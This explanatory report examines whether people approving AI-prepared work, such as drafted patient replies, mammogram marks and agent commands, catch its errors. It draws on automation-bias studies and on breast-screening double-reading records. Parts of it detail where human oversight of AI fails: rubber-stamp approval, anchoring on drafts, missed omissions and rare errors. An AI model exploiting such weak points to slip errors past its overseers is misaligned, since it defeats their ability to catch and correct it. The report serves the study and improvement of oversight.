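# Whether people who review AI-prepared work have enough context to catch its errors

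## What a reviewer of AI-prepared work sees and has to judge

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prepare much work that takes effect only after a person approves it. They draft replies to patients, mark suspicious areas on medical scans, write code changes and propose commands to run on someone's computer. The reviewer's job is to catch mistakes, and how many they catch depends on how careful they are, how much of the case they can see, and what answer the system has already shown them.

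Several large health systems in the United States, for example, use software that drafts answers to the messages patients send through their online records. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the screen, which shows the patient's message at the top and the AI's draft below it, and offers a choice between "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply".

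Suppose a woman writes to her doctor that she slipped on a garden step, knocked her head and bruised her knee, and asks what she can take for the knee. An AI drafts a kind, well-written reply suggesting rest, ice and a few days of ibuprofen. Neither her message nor the draft mentions that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. Her medication list includes warfarin, but it is in another tab. The doctor has a long queue of messages and can send the draft without opening the list.

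The message and the draft together are a *fragment*, a piece of a larger task that a reviewer sees and has to decide on. The medication list is part of the *context*, the information outside the fragment that the reviewer needs to judge it. For a scan, the context might be last year's images, and for a code change, what the program is meant to do. The draft is a *pre-filled output*, meaning a verdict, mark or text that reaches the reviewer before they have formed their own view. Pressing send is the *approval step*, the point where nothing proceeds until a person accepts, edits or rejects what the AI prepared.

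This draft has two errors. The ibuprofen is a *wrong-content error*, an error in something the draft says. The other is a *missing-content error*: the draft doesn't say that someone on warfarin who has hit their head needs a prompt check for bleeding inside the skull. If the doctor only deletes the ibuprofen, the reply is still dangerous, even though every remaining sentence is sound. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from spoken consultations, gives the likely reason such gaps are hard to spot: the reviewer has to recognise something that is absent. Even a careful line-by-line reading of the draft will not reveal it.

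The *catch rate* is the share of erroneous items that the reviewer stops or corrects. If a doctor receives ten faulty drafts and stops or corrects six, the catch rate is 60%. The rate depends on whether each draft or each error counts as an item. A doctor who strikes out the ibuprofen but overlooks the head injury has caught one of two errors, but the patient still gets a dangerous reply.

### Could the reviewer find the error, and do they look?

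A doctor who sends the ibuprofen reply may have had no way to know about the warfarin, perhaps because another hospital prescribed it and nobody updated the medication list. Or the list may have been correct and one click away, but the doctor did not open it. The harm to the patient is the same, but a clinic that wants to prevent the next case has to know which happened. Showing the list beside the draft helps a lot if the doctor lacked the information, but it may do little if the doctor was skimming.

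Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate these two questions, which writing on human review often combines. They ask first whether the relevant cues are available to the person, then whether the person notices them, and then whether the person interprets them correctly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw a similar distinction. They say a supervisor needs "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the situation, though not necessarily perfect knowledge, to know what to do and when. The supervisor also needs "self-control", which includes staying attentive. Their example is a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work so uneventful that almost anyone's mind would drift. They add that the person must have the power to change what happens and must want to prevent the harm.

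How easily a reviewer could find information varies, because even information within reach takes effort to fetch and use. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that when software flags a spot on an image, the doctor can easily check it by inspecting the spot, but checking a whole diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis alone. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, goes further and calls human review of general-purpose AI incoherent for many analytical tasks, since the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently. That is too strong as a general rule, because the doctor in the example can find the ibuprofen error by opening a list, without rewriting the reply. The objection has more force for tasks like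 reviewing a summary of a long case file, where reading the file may be the only way to find out what the summary omits.

Researchers can partly observe whether reviewers look at the information available to them. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based hiring, logged how long people spent on each level of detail, how often they clicked and how many pages they visited. Such logs show that someone opened a page, but not whether they took in what was on it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes an old classification of missed findings that illustrates the difference. In a search error, the image reader's eyes never land on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they rest on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, the reader looks at it long enough to weigh it but wrongly dismisses it. Automation researchers call a similar effect "looking but not seeing".

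Experiments can test separately whether reviewers have the information they need and whether they use it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave medical students a simulated prescribing system whose warnings were sometimes wrong. They also gave the students easy access to a standard drug reference and told them to trust it over the warnings, so missing information could not explain why a student followed a false warning. An experiment that hides part of the record from some reviewers tests the effect of missing information, because even diligent reviewers cannot check work against records they don't have.

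### Substantive and nominal approval

Two clinics each have doctors review 1,000 AI-drafted replies, 50 of which contain a dangerous error. The doctors stop 40 of the 50 at the first clinic and two at the second. Both clinics can truthfully report that a doctor approved every reply that went out.

The first clinic has *substantive approval*, meaning that the reviewer stops a useful share of the errors and so changes outcomes. The second has *nominal approval*, meaning that the step is recorded as human review but outcomes are almost the same as they would have been without it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains how the second clinic's design can be both common and a weak safeguard. A process can require a person to approve every output, yet that person provides no meaningful oversight if they only rubber-stamp the work.

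Other authors use different terms for this. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial from substantive review by what the reviewer does. A substantive reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. Legal texts such as the EU's AI Act use other wording. This report defines the terms by effect, following Sterz and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues, who both judge oversight by how far it reduces risk or harm.

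The share of errors caught is a better test of a review than the reviewer's behavior, which can mislead in both directions. One doctor may think about every draft for two minutes and never open the medication list, while another may glance at the list, spend ten seconds on the draft and catch most of the bleeding risks. But that share is harder to measure, because someone has to know how many errors there were, including the ones that got through, and an approval log doesn't record that. Where errors are rare, a clinic may go months without learning whether its reviewers catch them.

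The catch rate alone is not enough either, because a doctor who rejected all 1,000 drafts would catch every error but make the software useless. Medicine has a standard way of measuring both how many errors a reviewer catches and how many correct drafts they wrongly reject.

### Sensitivity and specificity

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that a test or a reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that the test or reader clears. Suppose 1,000 women come for breast screening and 10 of them have cancer. A reader calls back 8 of the 10, along with 50 of the 990 healthy women. The reader's sensitivity is 80%, and the specificity is about 95% (940 out of 990). Because cancer is rare in this group, 50 of the 58 women called back are healthy, even though the reader is fairly good.

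A reader who called nobody back would be right about 990 women in 1,000, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. For a reviewer of AI drafts, the equivalent of sensitivity is the catch rate, and the equivalent of specificity is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer lets through. Nominal approval can produce a high rate of agreement in the same way, so a reviewer's agreeing with the AI 99% of the time is little evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

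### Why so much of the evidence comes from medicine

Calculating these figures requires knowing the right answer in each case. In medicine that answer often arrives later, from a source that does not depend on the reviewer. A biopsy shows whether the shadow on the image was a tumour. A cancer diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round is called an "interval cancer", and radiologists can go back to the earlier images to see whether it was already visible, as *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* describes. Healthy-looking cases do not get a biopsy, and there are too few interval cancers to judge any one pair of readers reliably. Still, few other fields can check their answers this well, and even in medicine no laboratory test can establish what the best reply to a patient's message would have been.

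Medicine has also made second checks routine for decades. In *double reading*, two trained readers examine the same medical image and both verdicts count. Its main use is in breast screening, where it is standard in Europe, though one reader is the norm in the United States. Scotland's programme has used double reading since it began in 1990, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) describes Scotland's routine. A standard examination produces four X-ray images, two of each breast. Each reader decides whether to call the woman back for tests or invite her again in three years as usual. If the two disagree, a third reader looks at the images and both verdicts and makes the final decision, a step called *arbitration*.

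A *blinded second reader* cannot see the first reader's verdict. In Scotland, the second reader starts out blinded but may look up the first reader's verdict and identity. European guidelines once recommended blinding, but *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that the most recent version recommends it only in research studies, so programmes differ. A second reader who can see the first verdict is in much the same position as a doctor with an AI draft, because both have an answer in front of them before they give their own. But the first reader is a colleague, whose habits and experience the second reader may know.

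The other long record concerns *clinical decision support*, software that compares a patient's details with a store of medical knowledge and gives the clinician an assessment or recommendation. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, trace the computer versions to the 1970s. Many run on if-then rules that people wrote (if the patient takes warfarin and the doctor orders ibuprofen, show a warning), and others use machine learning to find patterns in data. Their output appears as alerts, reminders, ready-made sets of orders or lists of possible diagnoses. In the prescribing system that Lyell and colleagues built, the warning appeared after the student entered a prescription, and the student removed the drug or typed a reason for keeping it.

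A doctor who sees no warning from software like this may conclude that the prescription is safe and check less than they would have without the software. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of searching and judging for oneself. Lyell and colleagues use "commission error" for following a wrong recommendation and "omission error" for missing a problem because no alert appeared. An omission error in this sense is the reviewer's mistake, so it differs from a missing-content error, which is a gap in the draft.

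US rules on clinical decision-support software focus on whether a reviewer could find an error. Food and Drug Administration guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), sets four conditions for keeping such software outside medical-device regulation. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Whether clinicians actually do so has to be tested by experiment.

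### What each kind of study can show

Theoretical work is the easiest to do. Researchers can use a mathematical model of two checkers to work out exactly what must be true for the second to add protection, especially how often both miss the same cases. They can't use the model to find out how often real checkers meet that condition.

Screening records provide data that theory lacks, covering many thousands of readings of real patients with known diagnoses. But nobody assigned the readers at random to see or not see a colleague's verdict, and the records may omit what a researcher needs to know. De Vries and colleagues could not tell from their records whether a given second reader had looked at the first opinion. Programmes that switched between blinded and open reading allow a better comparison, though other things may have changed at the same time.

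In an experiment with *planted errors*, researchers insert the mistakes themselves, so they know how many there are and can calculate the share that reviewers catch. For instance, they might put errors into draft replies to patients and count how many the doctors send. This is the most direct measurement available, but it is not fully realistic. No patient suffers if a participant is careless, and the errors are usually far more frequent than in practice, which could make participants more alert. Sánchez makes this point about a mammography experiment with false AI suggestions, which can show that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

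Experiments that vary context give some reviewers the patient's history, the earlier images or the source text and withhold it from others. They are the clearest test of whether a reviewer could find the error. They tend to make context look somewhat more useful than it is at work, because the researchers have usually picked out the relevant material, which reviewers would normally have to find themselves.

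Studies in working clinics are realistic but give researchers less control. A trial that randomly assigns patients to AI-supported or ordinary care shows whether the AI and the person checking it help overall, but it does not by itself show how much of the benefit came from the checking. Records of edits show what doctors changed, but not whether an unedited draft was perfect or was never read.

The newest studies look at people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and pause to request permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that these requests blur the line between user and overseer. The person who wanted the job done quickly also has to decide whether to stop it. In these studies, researchers can record what people approve and what they open before approving. Judging whether an approval was right is harder than in a screening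 clinic, because a command can run exactly as intended and still be wrong for the task, and the user may not find out for weeks.

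## Theory: when a second check adds protection and when it does not

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 replies to patients and 40 of them contain a dangerous error. A doctor who catches 80% of the faulty drafts lets 8 through. At a catch rate of 33% about 27 get through, and at 14% about 34. If the AI errs on a share *e* of items and the reviewer's catch rate is *c*, the share of all items that go out with an error is

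*e*(1 − *c*)

Without review the share would be *e*, so the doctor's work prevents 32, 13 or 6 faulty replies per thousand in these three cases.

The formula does not include errors that reviewers introduce. If a doctor edits an error into 1% of the other 960 drafts, which are sound, that adds about 10 faulty replies, more than the 8 the doctor misses at a catch rate of 80%.

The catch rate in the formula must also be the rate for the errors this particular AI makes. A doctor who spots 80% of colleagues' errors may spot far fewer of the AI's if the AI tends to make mistakes on cases that also confuse the doctor.

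### When two checkers miss the same errors

If two checkers each miss 20 of the same 100 errors, and their misses are independent, the second checker does no worse on the errors the first one missed than on the others. The second then misses 20% of those 20 errors, so 4 get past both.

Now suppose the second checker misses 60% of the errors the first one missed. Then 12 errors get past both, three times as many as before. The second checker's overall miss rate can still be 20 in 100, with 12 misses among the 20 errors the first checker missed and 8 among the 80 the first checker caught. Testing each checker separately would not reveal the problem.

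Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked through this problem for software that marks suspicious features on mammograms for a human reader. If the software and the reader search the image separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is

P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two checkers tend to miss the same cases. In the example above, it is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. It is zero when their misses are independent, and negative when each checker does better on the cases the other is more likely to miss.

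Two checkers' misses can have a positive covariance even if neither checker influences the other, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and each checker misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each misses 20% overall. Both miss 0.25% of the easy cases and 12.25% of the hard ones, or 6.25% overall, compared with 4% if their misses were independent across all cases. Hiding the first checker's verdict from the second therefore removes one source of shared misses but does not prevent those that occur because a case is hard for both.

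When the reader looks at the image and the software's marks together, the marks may change what the reader does. For this situation Strigini and colleagues give the reader two miss rates, one for cancers that the software marked and one for cancers that it failed to mark. They illustrate the model with made-up numbers of a realistic size:

| | Software fails to mark it | Reader misses it when marked | Reader misses it when unmarked |
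|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers (90% of cases) | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult cancers (10% of cases) | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these figures, the reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's failures on easy cancers tenfold lowers the total only to 18.7%, because the reader does about as well on those cancers with or without a mark. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though these are much rarer. Improving the software cannot bring the total below the reader's miss rate on marked cancers unless the reader changes too.

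The gap between 40% and 90% may not mean that readers follow the software. Some cancers in the difficult group could be fairly easy for both the software and the reader to detect, and others hard for both, in which case the software's marks might have no influence on the reader. Strigini and colleagues warn that only more detailed data could settle which explanation is right, and that collecting it may be infeasible. The same doubt applies when a doctor approves a faulty draft, because the doctor might have made the same mistake without it.

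### How a reviewer comes to repeat the AI's mistakes

One route is *anchoring*, the tendency to keep a judgement too close to the first answer one sees. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, list it among the biases that AI may bring into breast imaging, along with automation bias and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). In the warfarin example, a doctor starting without the draft has to ask what this patient can safely take, which leads to her medication list. With the draft in front of them, the doctor is more likely to ask whether ibuprofen is reasonable for a bruised knee, and to approve it because it is reasonable for most patients.

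Readers of mammograms could avoid this by examining the images alone before looking at the software's marks. Strigini and colleagues thought this order was safer but doubted that readers would keep to it, because looking at both together is quicker.

Software can also mislead readers when it marks nothing. If they search the unmarked parts of an image less thoroughly, they become more likely to miss the same cancers the software missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that this kind of complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This fits a doctor with a queue of messages fairly well, because a drafted reply looks finished and the doctor's attention goes to work that nobody has started.

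Some errors can be recognised only with information that neither the AI nor the reviewer has. If the AI writes its reply from the patient's message alone, and the doctor judges it from the same message, both overlook the warfarin because the message doesn't mention it. Suppose that 12 of the 40 faulty drafts can be recognised only with facts that the doctor can't see. Even a perfect reader could then catch only 28, or 70%. A doctor who catches 80% of those 28 stops about 22 faulty drafts, or 56% of the 40. A second doctor looking at the same screen couldn't recognise the 12 either.

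#### Rare errors

Reviewers also do worse when errors are rare. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on the operators of automated plants, draws on older laboratory work to argue that even a highly motivated person can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A required click on "approve" probably has the same weakness.

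*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the laboratory work used signals that appear briefly and vanish, whereas a mammogram or a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Even with unlimited time, people still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports the explanation that, after many images with nothing to find, people inspect less of each one before deciding it is clear.

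Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on specialists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, into the normal screening workload of a hospital with 14 participating radiologists. Even with these additions, cancers made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers.

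Besides rarity, the two readings also differed in setting. The later one took place in a laboratory, and the readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), which would fit with readers there needing more evidence before calling a woman back, but the difference could be chance. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, other researchers have found the effect in airport security staff and in drivers looking for hazards, and it has proved hard to eliminate.

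If something similar happens with AI drafts, a better AI may bring less benefit than its error rate suggests. Suppose an upgrade cuts faulty drafts from 40 to 20 per thousand, and the doctors, who now rarely see an error, catch 60% of them instead of 80%. Eight faulty replies per thousand would still get through, the same number as before the upgrade.

#### Losing track of the case

Bainbridge's other main point is that someone who only monitors a task lacks the knowledge that comes from doing it. Plant operators kept a mental picture of the process, built from their own recent predictions and decisions, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to form it. When something goes wrong quickly, a person who has only been monitoring has to act on minimal information, with skills that have faded from disuse.

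A doctor who writes a reply from scratch has to read the patient's record to do it. When an AI writes the reply, the doctor no longer has that reason to read the record, and loses the knowledge that would have made the error obvious. The comparison with a plant operator is imperfect, because a chemical process may run out of control while the operator is catching up. The doctor can catch up at any time by spending a few minutes with the record, and a doctor who saw the patient last week may still have the knowledge needed.

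### Errors that consist of something missing

To notice that a draft leaves something out, a reviewer first has to work out what it should contain. In *From Process to Evidence*, a paper on AI-drafted legal documents, Williams (2026) contrasts a fabricated citation, which a lawyer can look up in a database, with a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. Williams concludes that a reviewer can find the missing precedent only by redoing the work, and that reviewing the output can't be enough "even in principle".

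Williams is right about a reviewer who reads nothing but the draft. But redoing only part of the work may often be enough. For example, a clinic could have its doctors check each draft reply about a head injury against a short list of what it must cover, including whether the patient takes a blood thinner.

Tests of AI reviewers support the idea that such a list matters. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took clinical notes based on recorded consultations and made flawed copies, some with a fact removed and others with content added or altered. They then had AI models score the notes against the transcripts. Across eight reviewer setups, the models scored the flawed copy below the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact had been removed, where chance would give 50%.

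Rewording the instructions or pooling several votes did not produce usable detection. It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which replaces the question "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about specific facts. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, along with 6% of the intact ones.

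*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found an even wider gap when AI models reviewed answer keys. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries that the researchers had added, but only 10% to 15% of the deletions. A stronger model with a full list of candidate answers still caught a larger share of the added errors than of the deletions, though the size of the gap changed.

It is less clear whether people have the same weakness. In *Fault trees*, a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, and found that people were "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams left out. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as plain errors, and suggest that the weakness may be specific to machine reviewers. Perhaps an experienced doctor already has a mental list of what a good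 reply contains. That would help the doctor notice missing standard advice about head injuries, but would help much less when the missing fact is specific to one patient.

Omissions are common enough for this to matter. They made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three published audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite.

### The argument that checking is easier than producing

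Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. Much professional work is similar, in that checking an answer can be faster than producing it. A doctor may need ten minutes to write a clear and kind reply to a patient, but only seconds to see that the dose in a draft is ten times too high. If a patient has hit their head and the AI supplies the routine advice about rest and ice, the doctor can spend the time saved on whether the injury is dangerous for this patient.

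Supporters of AI drafting can also point out that doctors make errors when they write replies themselves. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, doctors writing unaided make a dangerous error in 50, and the AI makes one in 40. If doctors catch only 33% of the AI's errors, about 27 faulty replies go out, little more than half as many as when doctors write unaided. The AI and the doctor may also have different blind spots, in which case even a mediocre AI is useful. Strigini and colleagues note that software could be very valuable if it were especially good at detecting the cancers that readers find hardest, even if it were much worse on most others.

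This is a strong argument for using the AI, but a weaker one for the approval step. In the example, the AI's better drafting accounts for 10 of the 23 errors avoided, and the clinic would still avoid those 10 if its doctors approved every draft unread.

Checking is most clearly easier than producing when the error is visible in the fragment itself, like the tenfold dose. It is also easier when a quick test gives a definite answer, such as looking up a citation. Williams notes that lawyers already have adequate tools for this, though a lookup shows only whether the cited case exists, not whether the draft has missed a more important one. In other tasks, a trusted source beside the draft makes checking easier. A reviewer with the medication list on the same screen can notice the warfarin at a glance.

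A trusted source is of limited use to a reviewer who doesn't have time to consult it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with relevant expertise to check an AI's grading of student tests against a printed sample solution. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were about interface design and don't provide the share of errors caught, but they show how a task that is easy for one item can become unmanageable for a batch.

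Reviewers may not use the time a draft saves for judgement either. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI tools that write clinical notes, observes that a doctor's sign-off is hard to sustain as a real check because of the volume of notes these tools make possible. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

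Bainbridge also describes a case in which checking may be impossible. If an organisation uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a decision, the person monitoring the computer has no sound basis for choosing which of its decisions to accept. The multiplication example avoids this problem because a person can test the factors without being able to find them. A doctor who has to approve a diagnosis that few doctors could have reached may have no such test.

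### Missing information and inattention predict different results

These mechanisms leave two accounts of a low catch rate: the reviewer lacked the facts, or had them within reach and didn't use them.

In two hypothetical clinics, doctors catch 14% of faulty drafts, or about 6 in 40. The first clinic has poor records, so its doctors can see enough to recognise only 7 of the 40 errors, and they catch 80% of those. Doctors at the second clinic could recognise all 40 from what is on their screens, but they miss most of them because they are rushed and skim.

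Completing the records at the first clinic could raise the number of errors caught from 6 to 32, if its doctors treat the new information as carefully as the old. Shortening the queue there, or asking doctors to note their own answer before they see the draft, could not raise the number above 7. At the rushed clinic, more information would do little, but either of those other changes should help.

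Adding a second doctor also helps distinguish the two explanations. Lapses of attention are partly random, so a colleague will catch some of what the first doctor skimmed over. If the two doctors' misses were fully independent, the rushed clinic would catch about 10 errors instead of about 6. The clinic with poor records would still catch only 7, however many colleagues looked at the same screen.

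The pattern of misses can also help distinguish missing information from inattention. If information is missing, careful and careless reviewers should miss the same errors, which nobody could catch from the fragment alone. If reviewers are inattentive, their misses should vary from one reviewer to the next, become more common when errors are rare, and include mistakes that are easy to see. The mammogram experiment fits inattention better. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic, all six readers in the later session found seven, so the signs of those seven had been in the images.

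Errors that every reviewer misses are weaker evidence of missing context, because reviewers can all miss an error in a very difficult case even when all the facts are on the screen. An experiment that varies context also has to control how the information appears. Moving a medication list from another tab to beside the draft would help a doctor who couldn't find it, but it might equally help one who hadn't bothered to open it. An experiment can avoid this problem by withholding the list entirely.

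## Screening records: second readers who can or cannot see the first verdict

At some breast-screening centres in England, the second reader of a mammogram can see the first reader's opinion, while at others the software shows the word "Entered" in its place. Both readers examine the same images, so the records show how seeing the first opinion affects a reader who already has the information needed to judge the case.

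Cooper and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, using the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. The second reader could not see the first verdict for 34.2% of the women.

When the first reader wanted to recall a woman (call her back for further tests), the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that verdict and 69.8% of the time if they could not. When the first reader judged the images normal, the second reader wanted to recall almost the same share of women whether they could see the verdict (2.32%) or not (2.33%). These estimates are for women at their first screening and are adjusted for age and for differences among readers and centres.

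Second readers at the open centres did not recall more of the women whom the first reader had cleared, so they were probably not just readier to recall women in general. A more likely explanation is that seeing a first reader's recall influenced them. A recall is unusual and suggests that a colleague saw something, whereas a "normal" gives the second reader very little information because first readers clear about 95% of women.

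### How visible agreement bypasses arbitration

Every centre sent disagreements between the two readers to arbitration. In the raw figures, blinded second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first readers' recalls, and those who could see the verdict disagreed with 33.0%. Out of 1,000 women whom a first reader wants to recall, about 386 would therefore go to arbitration under blinded reading and 330 under open reading. The other 56 would usually go straight for tests, because two readers appear to have reached the same conclusion separately. (A few centres also reviewed recalls on which both readers agreed.)

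First readers wanted to recall 39,407 women in the open group. If the whole difference came from second readers seeing the first verdict, about 2,200 of these women missed an arbitration they would have had under blinded reading. Some of those women had cancer and were better off going straight for tests. But most recalled women are healthy, and an arbiter could have spared some of them the tests.

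The overall results fit this account:

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women the first reader wanted to recall | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Women the second reader wanted to recall | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |
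| Specificity | 96.9% | 96.7% |

The *positive predictive value*, the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer, was higher with blinding because centres recalled about two fewer women per 1,000 while finding roughly as many cancers. The small differences in cancer detection and sensitivity could be due to chance.

The difference in recalls may not be due to blinding, because centres were not randomly assigned to blind the second reader. Fourteen centres almost always did so, 23 almost never did and six mixed the two, so the table largely compares different centres. Those that blinded the second reader may have had more experienced readers or screened a different population.

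Its first row shows a sign of this problem. First readers have no earlier verdict to copy, but they also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. The difference was 0.26 percentage points, more than half the second readers' difference of 0.45. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may also behave differently when they know a colleague will see their verdict, or that practice in reading independently may have trained them. Differences between centres are at least as plausible an explanation.

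Looking only at the six mixed centres removes some of those differences. Among the 179,573 women at these centres, blinding was associated with 12% lower odds of recall, close to the figure for the full data. But the software lets the first reader choose whether to hide the verdict and the second reader change that choice, so readers who worked blind may still have differed from those who did not.

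The finding on agreement is harder to explain away. If first readers at the open centres recalled more doubtful cases, independent second readers should have disagreed with them more often, but the second readers there disagreed less.

Scottish records suggest that a first verdict's influence depends on who gave it. De Vries and colleagues studied 11 readers who worked in 81 pairings on 83,265 sets of mammograms. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. Four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test also agreed with the same partners at different rates depending on who read first. If two readers worked independently, the order should not affect how often they agree.

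Pairs of readers that agreed more sent fewer cases to arbitration. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a pair scoring 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair scoring 0.4. The researchers found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but many pairs had read too few cases for a reliable estimate.

### What happens when every disagreement leads to a recall

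A Dutch programme provides a better comparison because the same region switched between blinded and open reading every month. The study covered 44,491 blinded and 42,996 open readings between 2009 and 2011 (Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015, *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*). There was no arbitration, so a woman went for tests if either reader wanted to recall her.

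Of the cancers found at screening or before the next screening round, the programme detected 83% with blinded reading and 76% with open reading. Blinded reading led to about 0.9 more cancers found at screening and 4.4 more recalls per 1,000 women. It also led to more biopsies on women who turned out not to have cancer. Weber and colleagues report 2.6 such biopsies guided by ultrasound per 1,000 screens with blinded reading, compared with 1.4 with open reading. For biopsies guided by X-ray, the rates were 5.9 with blinded reading and 4.7 with open reading.

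Under the Dutch rule, a woman has tests if either reader recalls her, so the second reader can change the outcome only by recalling a woman whom the first reader cleared. Unless first readers also changed their habits from month to month, second readers must have done this less often when they could see that the first reader had found nothing.

That conflicts with the English result, where a visible "normal" had no effect. The difference may come from what happens when only one reader wants to recall a woman. An English reader who doubts a colleague's "normal" passes the case to an arbiter. The Dutch reader sent the woman to hospital without further discussion, and so may have wanted to be surer before overruling a colleague. This is a guess, since neither study recorded readers' reasons.

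Blinding increased disagreement between readers in both countries, but its benefit depended on how the programme handled those disagreements. The Dutch programme recalled people when readers disagreed, so blinding led to more detected cancers and more false alarms. In the English centres, an arbiter settled disagreements, and blinding was associated with fewer false alarms and no clear change in the number of cancers detected.

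Arbitration can also discard correct recalls. Dutch researchers later asked a third radiologist to settle the disagreements from the blinded and open months. With blinded reading, this would have cut the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2%, but sensitivity would have dropped from 83% to 76%, the same as with open reading and no arbitration. With open reading, which produced fewer disagreements, sensitivity would have fallen from 76% to 73%. The third radiologist was judging old cases, and might have been more cautious with a patient waiting.

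A narrower use of arbitration might avoid most of this loss. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues considered sending the arbiter only the disagreements where the recalling reader had low suspicion. They found that this would lower the recall rate without lowering cancer detection or sensitivity, whether or not the second reader could see the first verdict.

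### What a blinded second reader adds

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) measured the second reader's contribution across 99,013 screens, after the Dutch region had moved permanently to blinded reading. First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers.

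Second readers recalled between six and seven healthy women for each additional cancer they found, while first readers recalled just under four per cancer. The additional cancers were also more often low grade (59% of the invasive ones, against 40% of those the first readers found). Some low-grade tumours would never have harmed the woman, so the 82 extra detections may have helped fewer than 82 women.

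The same figures show that blinding does not make two readers' misses independent, probably because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. The first readers detected 616 of 866 cancers, or 71%. The second readers caught 82 of the 250 that the first readers missed, or 33%. If they had been equally good and their misses independent, they would have caught about 71%. Part of this gap arises because the 250 include cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which were probably not visible at screening. But even if half of the cancers that appeared between rounds were invisible at screening, the second readers would have caught only about 49% of the visible cancers that the first readers missed, while the first readers would have detected 78% of all visible cancers.

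Coolen and colleagues also caution that a first reader might read differently if no second reader followed. First readers may search less carefully when they rely on a second, in which case a reader working alone would have found some of the second reader's 82 cancers.

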